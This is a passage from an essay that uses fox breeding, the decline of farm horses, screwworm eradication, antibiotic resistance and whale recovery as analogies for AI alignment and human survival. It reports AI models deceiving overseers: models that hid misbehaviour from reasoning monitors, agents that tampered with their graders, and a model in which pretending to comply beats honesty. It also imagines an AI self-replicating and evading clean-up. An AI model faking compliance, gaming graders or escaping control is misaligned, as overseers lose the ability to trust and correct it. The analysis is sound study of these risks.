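as long as $p$ is no larger than $c$. If shocks come in 2 per cent of cycles and service costs 10 per cent of a copy's resources, selection favours a lineage in which 20 per cent of the copies serve people and 80 per cent serve themselves.

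Those are ideal conditions. When people make mistakes, they restore some self-directed copies that have done no service, so the insurance is worth less. With the same two numbers, selection favours any service only if people judge correctly at least about 86 per cent of the time. Even if people judge perfectly, service disappears once a lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies by itself as people can.

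Rewards in normal times can achieve more. If people give extra resources worth a fraction $B$ of normal growth to the copies they judge aligned, every copy ends up serving them when

$$(2s - 1)B \ge c$$

This has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. If people are 95 per cent accurate and the cost is 10 per cent, a reward of just over 11 per cent is enough.

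Lo and Zhao doubt that such conditions would last. A lineage can invest in its own recovery and stop needing people. A growing AI population also spreads a fixed amount of human help more thinly. And judging AI systems takes effort while everyone may share the benefits, so people are tempted to leave it to others. If developers first enforce good behaviour and people later support all copies alike, the lineages that serve them lose ground. With a service cost of 5 per cent and 50 cycles in a human generation, a fully aligned lineage shrinks relative to a self-directed one by a factor of

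$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the parameters are hard to estimate. Most of their results also assume that AI behaviour adjusts immediately to whatever selection favours, although in some of their simulations the adjustment takes 12 to 45 human generations. The model covers AI systems' behaviour but not their goals, so none of its AIs plans ahead or lobbies the people who judge it. It also leaves out the companies that act as intermediaries between the public and the AI, and Hendrycks expects the problems to start with those companies.

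I would add one doubt about the insurance mechanism.

It relies on the copies in a lineage choosing independently, which is questionable when they all have the same weights. If every copy did the same thing in a given cycle, the lineage would not spread its risk across different behaviours.

### Whether developers can test for tameness

Belyaev's breeders could see the trait they wanted. A fox that licks a hand is friendly in the way they were selecting for, and it can't know that licking determines whether it will have pups. The breeders didn't need to understand the genes involved. Boudry and Friederich use the long history of breeding to argue that people can shape AI systems without understanding their inner workings. The fox experiment supports their argument as long as the behaviour in the test is genuine.

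Faking is where the comparison with AI runs into difficulty. In another part of their model, Lo and Zhao let developers cut the growth of any copy that they judge to be self-directed. Suppose that complying costs a copy 10 per cent of its growth, that pretending to comply costs 15 per cent, and that the evaluators misjudge one in ten of the copies that don't pretend. If the penalty is below about 12 per cent of growth, ignoring people pays best. Between 12 and 56 per cent, real compliance does. Above that, pretending wins, because honest copies sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake and pretenders never do. At a penalty of 90 per cent, an honest copy keeps

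$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.819$$

of its growth, while a pretender keeps 0.85. If pretending were cheaper than complying, no penalty would make compliance the best strategy.

This problem has occurred in practice. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment in which researchers penalized reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehaviour and kept doing it. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

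Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide selfish motives only if it already had some, so deception can't explain where selfishness comes from. This is a fair point about origins, but the reasoning models didn't need a wish to survive to learn concealment, because training rewarded it. A badly designed reward could also produce an unwanted aim, and the tests meant to remove that aim could then miss it.

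Developers have advantages over fox breeders because they can put the same model through thousands of situations, restore it to its earlier state each time and examine its internal workings. But they can't easily reproduce the most important situation, in which a very powerful AI deals with people who can no longer stop it. The fox test measures how a fox treats a handler who is stronger than it is, and the fox will live with handlers who are stronger than it is. Developers can simulate people losing control of an AI, but an AI that recognizes the simulation may behave better than it otherwise would, and a real trial could be impossible to reverse.

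## Horses after the engine

People keep tame foxes because they are pleasant company. Horses and mules were more valuable because they could pull ploughs and wagons, and for centuries people bred more of them as they found more work for them. Then tractors and trucks began to do the same work more cheaply. By 1950, American farms had fewer than a third as many horses and mules as in 1910, although a horse could still pull just as hard.

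When economists use this history to discuss wages, they usually compare machines to tractors, human workers to horses, and employers to the farmers who choose between them. Nate Soares uses it to discuss whether people will survive, and he compares AI to the farmer, who decides what to do with animals that are no longer needed.

### The decline on American farms

Farms in the United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915, roughly one for every four people. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) gives these counts:

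| Year | Horses and mules (millions) |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 |
| 1915 | 26.5 |
| 1920 | 25.2 |
| 1930 | 18.9 |
| 1940 | 13.9 |
| 1950 | 7.6 |
| 1960 | 3.1 |

City horses declined first, and the table seems to leave them out. Its total for 1920 is exactly the number of horses and mules on farms in the USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), which lists another 1.7 million horses that were not on farms. The number of these non-farm horses had fallen by nearly half from 3.2 million in 1910, while the number of horses on farms had hardly changed. Mules were the last to decline. *Less Horses*, a 1944 newspaper item, dates their peak to 1925.

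Tractors spread slowly, from about 246,000 on farms in 1920 to 4.69 million in 1954, when they first outnumbered horses and mules in the farm census (Southeast AgNet, 2026). *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959), by an economist at the Department of Agriculture, reports that the number of horses and mules fell by 44 per cent from 1920 to 1940, by 46 per cent in the 1940s and by 57 per cent from 1950 to 1958. The annual rate of decline rose from about 3 per cent to 6 and then 10, but the number of animals fell by around 600,000 a year throughout.

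At first, few of these animals went to slaughter. In 1940, when the farm herd shrank by 314,000, federally inspected plants killed about 19,000 horses and mules for animal food, equal to 6 per cent of the decline. From 1948 to 1958 slaughter averaged about 40 per cent of the decline, and most of the meat went into dog and cat food. The economic historians Olmstead and Rhode note in *Reshaping the Landscape* that many farmers kept their old horses after they bought machines, partly out of attachment.

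Even 40 per cent overstates the role of slaughter, because Csorba compares the number killed with the net fall in the herd rather than with all the animals that died. Until 1940, at least, the herd could have shrunk just because farmers bred too few foals. A herd with equal numbers at every age up to 20 would lose 5 per cent in its first year without any births, which is faster than the real decline before 1940. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in the demand for human labour wouldn't reduce births in quite the same way, though it could make children harder to afford.

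### When a horse costs more than it earns

Tractors were faster than horses and cheaper to run, and they needed no fuel when idle, whereas horses had to be fed every day. Csorba cites a 1943 study in the South in which farmers who used tractors instead of mules for certain jobs saved up to half of their operating costs per acre. Horses and mules remained in use longer on small farms where a tractor wasn't worth buying. About two thirds of the farms that still worked them in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days that year.

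A small invented example shows how a good horse can stop being worth keeping. It borrows its quantities from *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. A horse can plough 1 acre a day or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile). A tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. A farmer who owns both has three acres to plough each day and can sell any spare hauling at 10 cents a ton-mile. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor saves a fifth of a day and hauls ten more ton-miles, so the horse's day is worth

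$$\frac{50}{5} \times 10 = 100 \text{ cents}$$

Feed and stabling cost 80 cents a day, so the farmer keeps the horse. Then a better tractor comes out that can plough 8 acres a day. The horse's acre now saves only an eighth of the tractor's day, which is worth

$$\frac{50}{8} \times 10 = 62.5 \text{ cents}$$

The horse ploughs exactly as well as before, but it loses the farmer 17.5 cents a day, so the farmer sells it.

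Some machines have the opposite effect. If the tractor got better only at hauling and could do 100 ton-miles a day, the horse's acre would be worth 200 cents at the same prices, because each hour the tractor spent ploughing would take it away from more hauling. Railways did something similar for real horses. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833, but trains also brought more goods and passengers to stations, and horses carried them the last few miles. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Steam had replaced horses on long journeys, and the internal combustion engine eventually replaced them on short journeys and in farm work too.

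The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to the economic historian Gregory Clark, quoted in *Will smarter computers replace humans?* (Greenspun, 2008). Clark says there was always a wage at which all the horses could have kept working, but "that wage was so low that it did not pay for their feed".

In America the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930 as tractors spread, which slowed the replacement of horses but didn't stop it. A reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* asked why the value of a horse's work should have fallen faster than the price of its feed. The author guessed that the other costs of keeping a horse were the reason, since tractors didn't make stables, vets or the farmer's time any cheaper.

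### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists think that comparative advantage protects human workers from a similar fate. Under David Ricardo's theorem, two parties can both gain if each does what it is relatively best at, even when one is better at everything. The economist Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that comparative advantage "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform", however capable robots become.

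The horse in the example has a comparative advantage in ploughing. It gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for every acre it ploughs, while the first tractor gives up 10. The better tractor gives up 6.25, so the horse still has its advantage when the farmer sells it. The theorem shows that trade can leave both sides better off than without it. But it doesn't guarantee that either side will earn enough to live on, so the weaker side can earn more than it would alone and still not enough to survive. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) criticizes Mokyr's paper on these grounds, pointing out that a writer a century earlier could have offered horses the same reassurance.

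The theorem also leaves out the effort of dealing with the weaker party. One commenter asked how little a toddler would have to charge to cook dinner before an adult should accept the offer. The adult would have to supervise the toddler and clean up, so even free help might leave the adult worse off.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2024 that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't imply "Horses won't get sent to glue factories after cars roll out." *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* agrees with the conclusion but objects that the law never applied to horses. In Ricardo's example, neither England nor Portugal would accept a deal that left it worse off, because each could refuse to trade and live on its own cloth and wine. Horses didn't own themselves, so they couldn't refuse a bad deal.

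The two explanations lead to different worries about people. Someone whose wage fell below the cost of living could still live off their own land instead of trading, if they had any and others respected their ownership. A much stronger AI might not respect it. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have grown richer by trading with Native Americans but may have grown richer still by taking their land.

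Ricardo came to doubt that machines would always leave workers better off. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) quote an 1821 letter in which he wrote that if machinery could do all the work of labour, "there would be no demand for labor". As a member of Parliament, he had seen what power looms did to the cotton industry.

### Human workers as horses

The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known comparison between workers and horses. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes his 1982 warning that human labour might not remain the principal factor of production. He explained his reasoning in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. Steam power replaced human muscle, but people still had to guide the machines, so demand for mental work grew and wages rose for two centuries. Computers can do the guiding too,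 so Leontief concluded that humans' role in production would shrink as horses' had. Wage cuts could postpone this, just as smaller oat rations could have delayed the switch from horses to tractors, but such cuts have a limit and machines keep improving.

So far, this hasn't happened. American unemployment was above 10 per cent when Leontief wrote in 1982 and has generally been far lower since, and median real wages haven't fallen. Most economists reject the comparison. But anyone who predicted the end of the working horse during the first century of railways would have been wrong for the same reason, since machines that replaced horses in one job created other jobs for them. Over the past forty years, computers have been more like the railway than the tractor, but a later machine could still do nearly everything a worker can.

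A better objection is that AI could make almost everything cheaper, including food and housing, whereas tractors mainly made feed cheaper. Low wages might then be enough to live on. In a comment, the author of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sketches a model of this. People produce goods with the help of equipment, fully automated machines produce the same goods without people, and investors put their money into whichever pays better. Let $A_h$ be the productivity of people with equipment and $A_r$ that of full automation. With a standard value for the importance of equipment, the amount of goods that a worker's wage can buy is proportional to

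$$A_h \left(\frac{A_h}{A_r}\right)^{1/2}$$

Wages hold steady if people's own productivity ($A_h$) grows a third as fast as that of automation ($A_r$). If automation improves by 10 per cent a year and people's own productivity by 2 per cent, the wage falls by nearly 2 per cent a year and halves in just under 40 years. Total output keeps growing because the automated machines keep improving, but the gains go to their owners.

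Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, is more concerned with speed. In the essay *Horses* (December 2025), he argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries with little effect on horses, and that 90 per cent of American horses then disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He hopes people will get two decades, as horses did, but expects much less.

Jones's figure is too high. On Kilby's counts, horse numbers fell by about 60 per cent between 1930 and 1950, and a fall of nearly 90 per cent took 45 years, from 1915 to 1960. Jones is right about the longer pattern, though, because American horse numbers kept rising through decades of improvement in steam engines. The invented example suggests why. A farmer could keep the horse while the value of its work fell from 100 cents a day to 81, then replace it after one more small improvement in the tractor. Farms reached that point at different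 times, which spread the change out. AI could spread faster than tractors did, because manufacturers had to build millions of tractors, while a developer can offer a new model to all its customers at once if it has enough computers to run it.

### Horses that people keep because they like them

Horses survived, and their numbers recovered once people began to keep them mainly for pleasure. The size of the recovery is uncertain. Surveys from 2001 to 2003 put the American total between 3.75 and 9.2 million, depending on which owners they covered. Kilby considers the highest figure the most accurate, though it comes from the American Horse Council, a lobbying group that benefits from large numbers. Of those 9.2 million horses, 3.9 million were for recreation, 2.7 million for showing and 0.8 million for racing, according to US Equestrian's *Most Comprehensive Horse Study Ever*.

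The council's later totals are lower, at 7.2 million horses in EquiManagement's *AHCF Announces Results of 2017 Economic Impact Study* and 6.65 million, or about one for every fifty people, in the American Horse Council's *Economic impact study* (2023). The farm census count, which misses many horses kept at suburban homes, also fell, from 4.0 million horses and ponies in 2007 to 3.6 million in 2012, according to USDA APHIS. The recovery may therefore have peaked. Traditional work horses account for $6.4 billion of the industry's $177 billion economic impact, or less than 4 per cent, by the council's 2023 figures.

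Horses still exist, which is an obvious objection to using them as a warning. Soares replies that they survive because some people enjoy having them around, and that an AI that felt the same way about humans would spare them too. But the AI would have to prefer humans to anything else it could make from the same materials, and he thinks nobody knows how to build an AI with that preference. His answer makes human survival depend on whether an AI would like having people around, rather than on whether they would be useful to it.

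People would be safer with an AI that cared about them than with one that merely found them useful. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, which might give it a reason to keep people, but it could make far more symmetrical things from the same atoms. Even if it insisted on humans, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical ones and store them using few resources, much as egg farmers keep hens. They conclude that an AI would keep people alive and well only if it cared about them at least a little.

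Such a preference may be easier to come by than Soares thinks. One commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* suggested that people enjoy riding because horses were once useful, and that the enjoyment outlasted the need. Human drives can persist in this way after their original effect is gone, as the sex drive does when people use contraception. An AI that learned from human writing and approval might likewise keep some fondness for people after it stopped needing them. This is speculative, and people mostly like riding, racing and showing horses, which may have little to do with what horses want.

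The cost of keeping horses also limits what people will do for them out of affection. A 1971 law protects wild horses on federal land, and by 2006 the government was keeping about 26,000 surplus horses and burros in holding facilities, which cost about $20 million a year. To save money, Congress had already allowed officials to sell those nobody would adopt, with no conditions on what the buyers did with them.

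Leontief compared workers to horses as a warning about what markets would do if voters left them alone. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), because they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses had been able to join a political party, Congress might have put 20 million of them out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. He proposed that people work shorter hours and receive part of their income from the state.

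Horses also owned nothing. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people, by contrast, own the AIs and will spend the gains on things that other people make. This helps people who own shares or land, or who can sell something to those who do. Everyone else depends on how much the owners want from them, or on taxes and benefits of the kind Leontief proposed.

Votes and property protect people only while they can enforce their rights. That would be harder against an AI with its own aims, which would be more like the farmer who decided what happened to the horses than the tractor that replaced them. But people, unlike horses, are building the machines that might replace them.

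## Screwworm flies and resistant bacteria

Governments deliberately set out to eliminate the New World screwworm, unlike farmers, who had nothing against the horses they replaced with tractors. The screwworm, a fly about the size of a housefly, lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat the living flesh and can kill an untreated cow within two weeks. From the 1950s, the United States and its neighbours drove the fly out of North America and most of Central America. It began to return in 2023 and is now back in Texas.

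People have also fought disease-causing bacteria with antibiotics since the 1940s. Antibiotics have saved a huge number of lives, but they keep getting less effective because bacteria have evolved resistance to every major class of them. Neither the fly nor the bacteria understand what people are doing to them, so a gap in intelligence can't explain why people did so much better against the fly than against the bacteria.

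### How sterile males shrink a population

A female screwworm usually mates only once. If her mate is sterile, her eggs don't hatch. Workers in fly factories therefore breed screwworms by the million and sterilize the pupae with gamma rays, and aircraft scatter the adults over infested areas. Like the contraception people choose for themselves, this sterile insect technique separates sex from reproduction, but humans impose it on the flies.

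Edward Knipling (1955), in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*, set out the principle. Suppose that an area has one million wild females and one million wild males, and that people release two million sterile males in every generation. If the females can't tell the males apart, only one in three has a fertile mating. Bull and Gomulkiewicz (2022), in *The sterile insect technique is protected from evolution of mate discrimination*, use a version of the same model, which gives

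$$F_{\text{next}} = b\,F \times \frac{M}{M + S}$$

where $F$ and $M$ are the numbers of wild females and wild males (assumed equal), $S$ is the number of sterile males, and $b$ is the number of daughters from each fertile mating that survive to breed. With $b$ = 1, the population would stay constant if people left it alone. With the releases, it collapses:

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Chance of a fertile mating |
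|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 14.3% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 2.3% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 0.06% |
| 5 | fewer than 1 | | |

An insecticide that killed two thirds of the flies in each generation would work equally well at first, but it would leave 12,346 females in the fifth generation. Sterile males become more effective as wild flies become scarcer, because the same two million compete with fewer wild males.

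Real insects can multiply quickly when they have room. *Historical applications of induced sterilisation in field populations of mosquitoes* includes a table for a population that starts with a million fertile males and receives nine million sterile ones per generation. Although the figures imply that the population would grow fivefold per generation without the releases, it falls to 50 after four generations and to zero after five.

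Two million sterile males would not be enough against an insect like that. In the formula, the population shrinks only if $M$ is smaller than $S/(b-1)$, which here is 500,000. A population of 400,000 males falls to 333,333 in the next generation, but one of 600,000 grows to 692,308. So a fixed release can suppress a wild population for years and then fail once that population passes the threshold. After that, each round of growth makes the same release less effective.

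### Why screwworms rarely evolve a defence

Insects often become resistant to insecticides, but they are very unlikely to evolve a direct defence against sterile males. *Conceptual framework and rationale* explains that radiation damages sperm in so many ways that no mutation in the female could make up for all of them. Females could instead evolve to avoid sterile males, and any that did would have a great advantage. Wild female melon flies in Japan came to reject the released males, but according to *Release of genetically engineered insects*, the programme still eradicated the melon fly by changing the number it released.

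Bull and Gomulkiewicz's model suggests why such a defence usually comes too late. In one scenario, there were three million sterile males and 330,000 wild females, a few of which had a fourfold preference for fertile males. When these choosy females started at 0.9 per cent of all females, their share kept rising, but the population still died out. Most of the other females failed to breed, so fertile males eventually became so rare that even a choosy female was unlikely to find one. When the choosy females started at 3 per cent, the population survived, but 5 per cent more sterile males would have wiped it out.

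This protection depends on keeping up the releases. In the model, choosiness can evolve if people repeatedly stop the releases too early. It can also survive if people cut them in proportion to the shrinking population, as an agency with a tight budget might well be tempted to do.

The factory flies also evolve. Over generations, factory life favours males that breed well there but may do badly in the wild. Bull and Gomulkiewicz note that this weakened the American screwworm programme in the 1970s, until staff replaced their stock with wild flies.

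### Eradication and return

The first full success came on the Caribbean island of Curaçao in 1954. The US Department of Agriculture declared every state except Texas free of screwworms in 1966, and Texas followed in 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). At the height of the campaign, the United States and Mexico produced up to 500 million sterile flies a week (Fortune, 2026). Mexico was free of the fly by 1991 and Panama by 2006.

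The campaign stopped there. Screwworms still live across much of South America, so the United States and Panama kept up a barrier in the Darién Gap, the forested land next to Colombia. For years they maintained it by releasing about 20 million sterile flies a week, which cost the United States roughly $20 million a year.

In 2022, inspectors found 621 cases in the barrier zone, the most since 2006, and in early 2023 the fly got through. No government has announced a cause. The Department of Agriculture has pointed to poor wound care by farmers, supply problems at the fly factory, and the number of cattle in Darién, which rose from about 64,000 in 2006 to 133,000 in 2022. Some researchers suspect that the factory strain had again become worse at competing for mates. The formula's threshold makes the cattle a plausible cause, since more hosts can support more wild flies. The release had stayed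 the same until 2022, when Panama's factory raised its output by only a fifth, from 20 to 24 million flies a week.

The screwworm fly reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and a calf in Zavala County, Texas, in June 2026. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that by October, Mexico and Central America had reported more than 209,400 cases in animals and 2,850 in people. Mexico's cumulative count of animal cases rose from 16,628 in March to 30,522 in June, according to *Gusano barrenador avanza al norte* (Ávila, 2026). By 2 December, Mexico had also recorded 899 human cases and ten deaths, according to *Suman 899 casos de miasis en humanos por gusano barrenador en México* (Rodríguez Calva, 2026).

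The American total is much smaller but is growing fast. It was 45 animals on 10 August, 116 in early November and, according to Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026), 218 in early December. Texas had 13 new cases in one week of November, 24 the next week and 37 the week after.

The technique still works in principle, but there aren't enough flies. Panama's factory makes about 100 million a week. A second plant opened in Chiapas, Mexico, in June, and by September the United States had released a billion flies into Texas, according to Christensen in *A billion flies are now in the screwworm fight*. But at the end of November, Davies (2026) found in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* that a shortage was holding back the response. A large plant in Texas won't reach its initial target of 100 million a week until November 2027. Existing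 factories also release both sexes, although only the males suppress the wild population. USDA has developed a male-only strain that it expects to double the useful supply.

In Mexico, the new effort began releasing sterile flies in July. New animal cases were about 10 per cent higher in the next two months than in the two months before, according to unomasuno's *Suben casos de barrenador en 10%, a pesar de moscas estériles*. The releases had not yet reversed the outbreak, though cases might have risen much further without them.

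People have also hindered each other's efforts against the screwworm. In 2025 the American agriculture secretary complained that Mexico was restricting the aircraft that dropped the flies and charging import duties on the flies themselves. Her Mexican counterpart replied that the American contractor had not completed its paperwork. According to El Economista's *Ingreso de ganado ilegal de Centroamérica a México arriesga el combate* (2026), the head of Mexico's main farming council warns that cattle brought in illegally from Central America are putting the campaign at risk. The two governments have now signed a joint eradication plan, according to Cuarto Poder's *Firman plan contra gusano barrenador*.

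From fiscal year 2024 to May 2026, the Department of Agriculture committed about $1 billion in emergency money to fighting the screwworm. Most of that is for the Texas plant, which will last for years, but the same $1 billion would have paid the American share of the old barrier for half a century.

### How bacteria become resistant

Suppose one cell division in a hundred million produces a mutation that protects a bacterium from a drug. An infection that has grown to a billion cells has been through about a billion divisions, so the mutation has probably occurred around ten times before the patient takes the first pill. The drug kills the other cells and leaves the resistant ones with less competition. If resistant cells divide every half hour, a single survivor could have a billion descendants in 15 hours. Usually the immune system destroys the survivors before they multiply that much,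 which is one reason antibiotics cure so many people.

In 2016 a team at Harvard made this process visible. They poured bands of jelly into a dish more than a metre long, with no antibiotic at the ends and the highest dose in the middle. *E. coli* bacteria spread from the ends, stopped at the edge of each stronger band, and advanced wherever a mutant appeared that could survive the higher dose. After about ten days, their descendants were living in a thousand times the dose of the antibiotic, trimethoprim, that had stopped the original bacteria.

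Doctors can make resistance less likely by giving two drugs at once. If a mutation that gives resistance to each drug turns up once in a hundred million divisions, and the two mutations are independent, both turn up together only once in ten thousand trillion. This is why tuberculosis patients take several drugs. But bacteria can also get resistance genes from their neighbours, including those of other species, on small rings of DNA called plasmids. They can pick up loose DNA from dead cells too, and viruses sometimes carry genes between them. One plasmid may carry resistance genes for several drugs, so a cell can become resistant to all of them in a single step, without a series of unlikely mutations.

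Many antibiotic resistance genes are much older than medicine. Some soil microbes produce antibiotics that kill their competitors, and other microbes have long had defences against these antibiotics. A 2011 study in *Nature* found resistance genes in 30,000-year-old permafrost. Human use of antibiotics often makes existing resistance genes more common rather than creating new ones.

### Deaths and new drugs

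The best estimates of the damage come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance (GRAM) project. Its first worldwide study, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, attributed 1.27 million deaths in 2019 to resistant bacteria, meaning that these people would have lived if the same infection had responded to the drugs. The study linked 4.95 million deaths to resistant bacteria, counting everyone who would have lived if they had never had the resistant infection.

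GRAM's 2024 study estimated that 1.14 million deaths in 2021 were attributable to resistance and 4.71 million were associated with it. The drop from the earlier estimates may not reflect improvement, because the project had revised its data and methods, and the pandemic had changed how other infections spread. The study forecast 1.91 million attributable deaths in 2050, and about 39 million in total from 2025 to 2050. These numbers are rough, since many poor countries have few laboratories that can test for resistance. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from resistance fell by more than half in children under five but rose by more than 80 per cent in people over 70. Vaccines and cleaner water protect children from infections whether or not the bacteria are resistant.

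The World Health Organization's surveillance report of October 2025 found that one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotics. Resistance had risen since 2018 in more than 40 per cent of the bacterium-drug combinations that the WHO tracks. The share among all infections may be lower than one in six, because hospitals with few resources tend to test patients whose treatment has already failed.

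AI has begun to speed up the search for new drugs. In August 2025, a team led by James Collins at MIT reported in *Cell* that generative models had proposed more than 36 million compounds. The team made 24 of them, and seven killed bacteria selectively. The best two were NG1, which reduced drug-resistant gonorrhoea infections in mice, and DN1, which did the same for MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Another program, SyntheMol-RL, produced a compound called synthecin that worked against wound infections in mice. The teams had not yet tested any of the three compounds in people.

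Even after a company finds a new antibiotic, it may struggle to make money from it. Doctors rightly hold new antibiotics in reserve to delay resistance, so their makers sell very little. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

### Why people did better against the fly

A screwworm takes about three weeks to go from egg to breeding adult. A bacterium that divides every half hour goes through about a thousand generations in that time, though most divide more slowly inside the body. Population size matters too. A mutation that occurs once in a hundred million births would probably be absent from the two million flies in the worked example but would occur about ten times in the billion-cell infection.

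People can eradicate even a microbe that multiplies quickly and in large numbers, as they did with smallpox by 1980. The smallpox virus lived only in humans, so it could not return once vaccination had broken every chain of infection. The screwworm still lived in South America, but only a narrow strip of land connected that continent to the cleared area. Resistant bacteria live in human guts, farm animals, soil and rivers, so nobody could eradicate *E. coli*. Nobody would want to either, because many of these bacteria are harmless most of the time and some are useful.

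Bleach and steam easily kill bacteria on a hospital floor, regardless of which antibiotics the bacteria can survive. But doctors can't put bleach into a patient's blood. Resistant bacteria survive there because people want to keep the patient alive, which limits doctors to treatments that harm bacteria and spare human cells.

The two campaigns also differ in how many people must cooperate. A few agencies can decide to breed and release flies, and each success makes the next release more effective. Keeping antibiotics effective depends on millions of doctors, patients and farmers, each of whom may benefit from using a drug today while everyone shares the harm from resistance later. Every use also gives resistant strains an advantage, so the drugs tend to become less effective the more people rely on them.

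Resistance can fall when people manage to use fewer antibiotics. In 2017 China banned farmers from adding the antibiotic colistin to animal feed to promote growth. Among *E. coli* samples from pigs, the share resistant to colistin fell from 34 per cent in 2015–16 to 5 per cent in 2017–18. Resistance often slows a bacterium's growth, so susceptible strains can recover once the drug is gone, although in other cases resistance has persisted for years.

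### What a mindless opponent can do

The precedent argument assumes that humans overrode other species and the targets of natural selection wherever these conflicted with human goals. Bacteria are a large exception. Natural selection can act on billions of bacterial variants at once, without any understanding of chemistry, while a research team needs years to develop one drug. If the stronger optimizer is the one that prevails more often, then natural selection is stronger than human research in a patient whose infection no longer responds to any treatment.

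Bacteria have kept people from defeating them completely, but they aren't winning overall. Infectious diseases kill a far smaller share of people than they did in 1900, and sanitation and vaccines still work where antibiotics fail. The screwworm's return is even weaker evidence that other species can defeat people, because the fly isn't known to have evolved a defense against sterile males. It survived in a place that people had decided not to clear, and it spread when the barrier was no longer strong enough.

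Someone who accepts the precedent argument could reply that the bacterial stalemate reflects the limits of human intelligence. People design drugs slowly and coordinate badly, and something much more capable might produce new antibiotics faster than bacteria could adapt, or find a treatment that is harder to resist. The compounds from MIT are a small step in that direction. If AI does end the stalemate, the case will support the argument it now seems to weaken, because it will show that bacteria could withstand roughly human ability but not much more. Until then, it shows that a large lead in intelligence isn't always enough to overcome another species.

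### Whether people would hold out as bacteria do

People lack most of what protects bacteria. A human generation takes at least 25 years, while AI developers release new models several times a year. There are eight billion people, but a single human body contains tens of trillions of bacteria. People are also large, easy to find and dependent on farms, water supplies and power stations. In these respects, people are more like the screwworm, which was vulnerable because its females usually mate only once.

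Unlike flies, people can work out what is happening to them and change their behaviour within days. They can also pass useful ideas to strangers, much as bacteria pass on plasmids. These abilities are probably the best reason to think that people could push back. But they depend on reasoning and communication, and a superintelligence would by definition reason better than people and very likely communicate better too. Bacteria hold people off through a vast number of trials that each use few resources, which people can't match. It isn't obvious what equivalent people would have against an AI that could experiment and replicate faster than they can.

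Bacteria also "succeed" against drugs despite losses that no person would accept. A drug that kills 99.999 per cent of a billion cells leaves 10,000, which could grow back to a billion in under nine hours if they divided every half hour. The same proportional loss would leave 80,000 people alive, which might count as survival for the species but hardly as holding off an AI.

The comparison is more hopeful for as long as an AI depends on human workers for things such as electricity and computer chips. Like the doctor, the AI couldn't use its harshest methods without damaging something it wanted to keep. Robots that could do those jobs would remove this protection.

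Counting on an AI to become careless would also be risky. Human attention to the screwworm varied with budgets and politics, whereas a single AI could keep watch for decades with little effort. Several AIs with different priorities might be less consistent. Even then, the fly could spread again during a lapse only because it survived in South America, and people under an AI that controlled the whole Earth would have no such refuge.

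If an AI began copying itself across the internet, people would be in much the same position as doctors fighting resistant bacteria. The AI would multiply quickly and could hide in many places, including as stored copies that weren't running. Removing it would require cooperation from everyone who owned an infected computer, and a partial clean-up would leave the copies best at escaping detection. Those copies might also plan ahead, which bacteria can't. But they would need electricity and powerful chips, and people can find and switch off a data centre far more easily than they can clear a resistance gene from the soil.

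## Whales and mountain gorillas that humans chose to protect

While governments were driving the screwworm out of North America, they were also starting to protect species that people could have wiped out, including humpback whales and mountain gorillas. The humpback population in the western South Atlantic fell to about 440 in the 1950s and is now roughly 25,000. Mountain gorilla numbers were lowest around 1981 and have increased since.

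Some people find these recoveries hopeful because, if humans gave up a little to spare some species, an AI with far more resources might spare humans by giving up even less. That hope is stronger if people acted out of concern for the animals than if they acted because whales were no longer profitable to kill and gorillas had become worth more alive.

### The humpbacks of the western South Atlantic

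These whales breed off Brazil and feed near South Georgia, an island on the way to Antarctica where whalers set up their first stations in 1904. Within about twelve years, they had caught nearly 25,000 humpbacks there. Zerbini, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the recovery of an Antarctic predator from historical exploitation*, reconstructed the population from catch records and modern surveys:

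| Year | Estimated humpbacks |
|---|---|
| 1830 | 27,200 |
| 1904 | 24,700 |
| 1926 | 700 |
| 1958 | 440 |
| 2006 | 12,900 |
| 2019 | 24,900 |

Their model adds each year's natural growth and subtracts each year's kills:

$$N_{t+1} = N_t + r N_t\left[1 - \left(\frac{N_t}{K}\right)^{2.39}\right] - C_t$$

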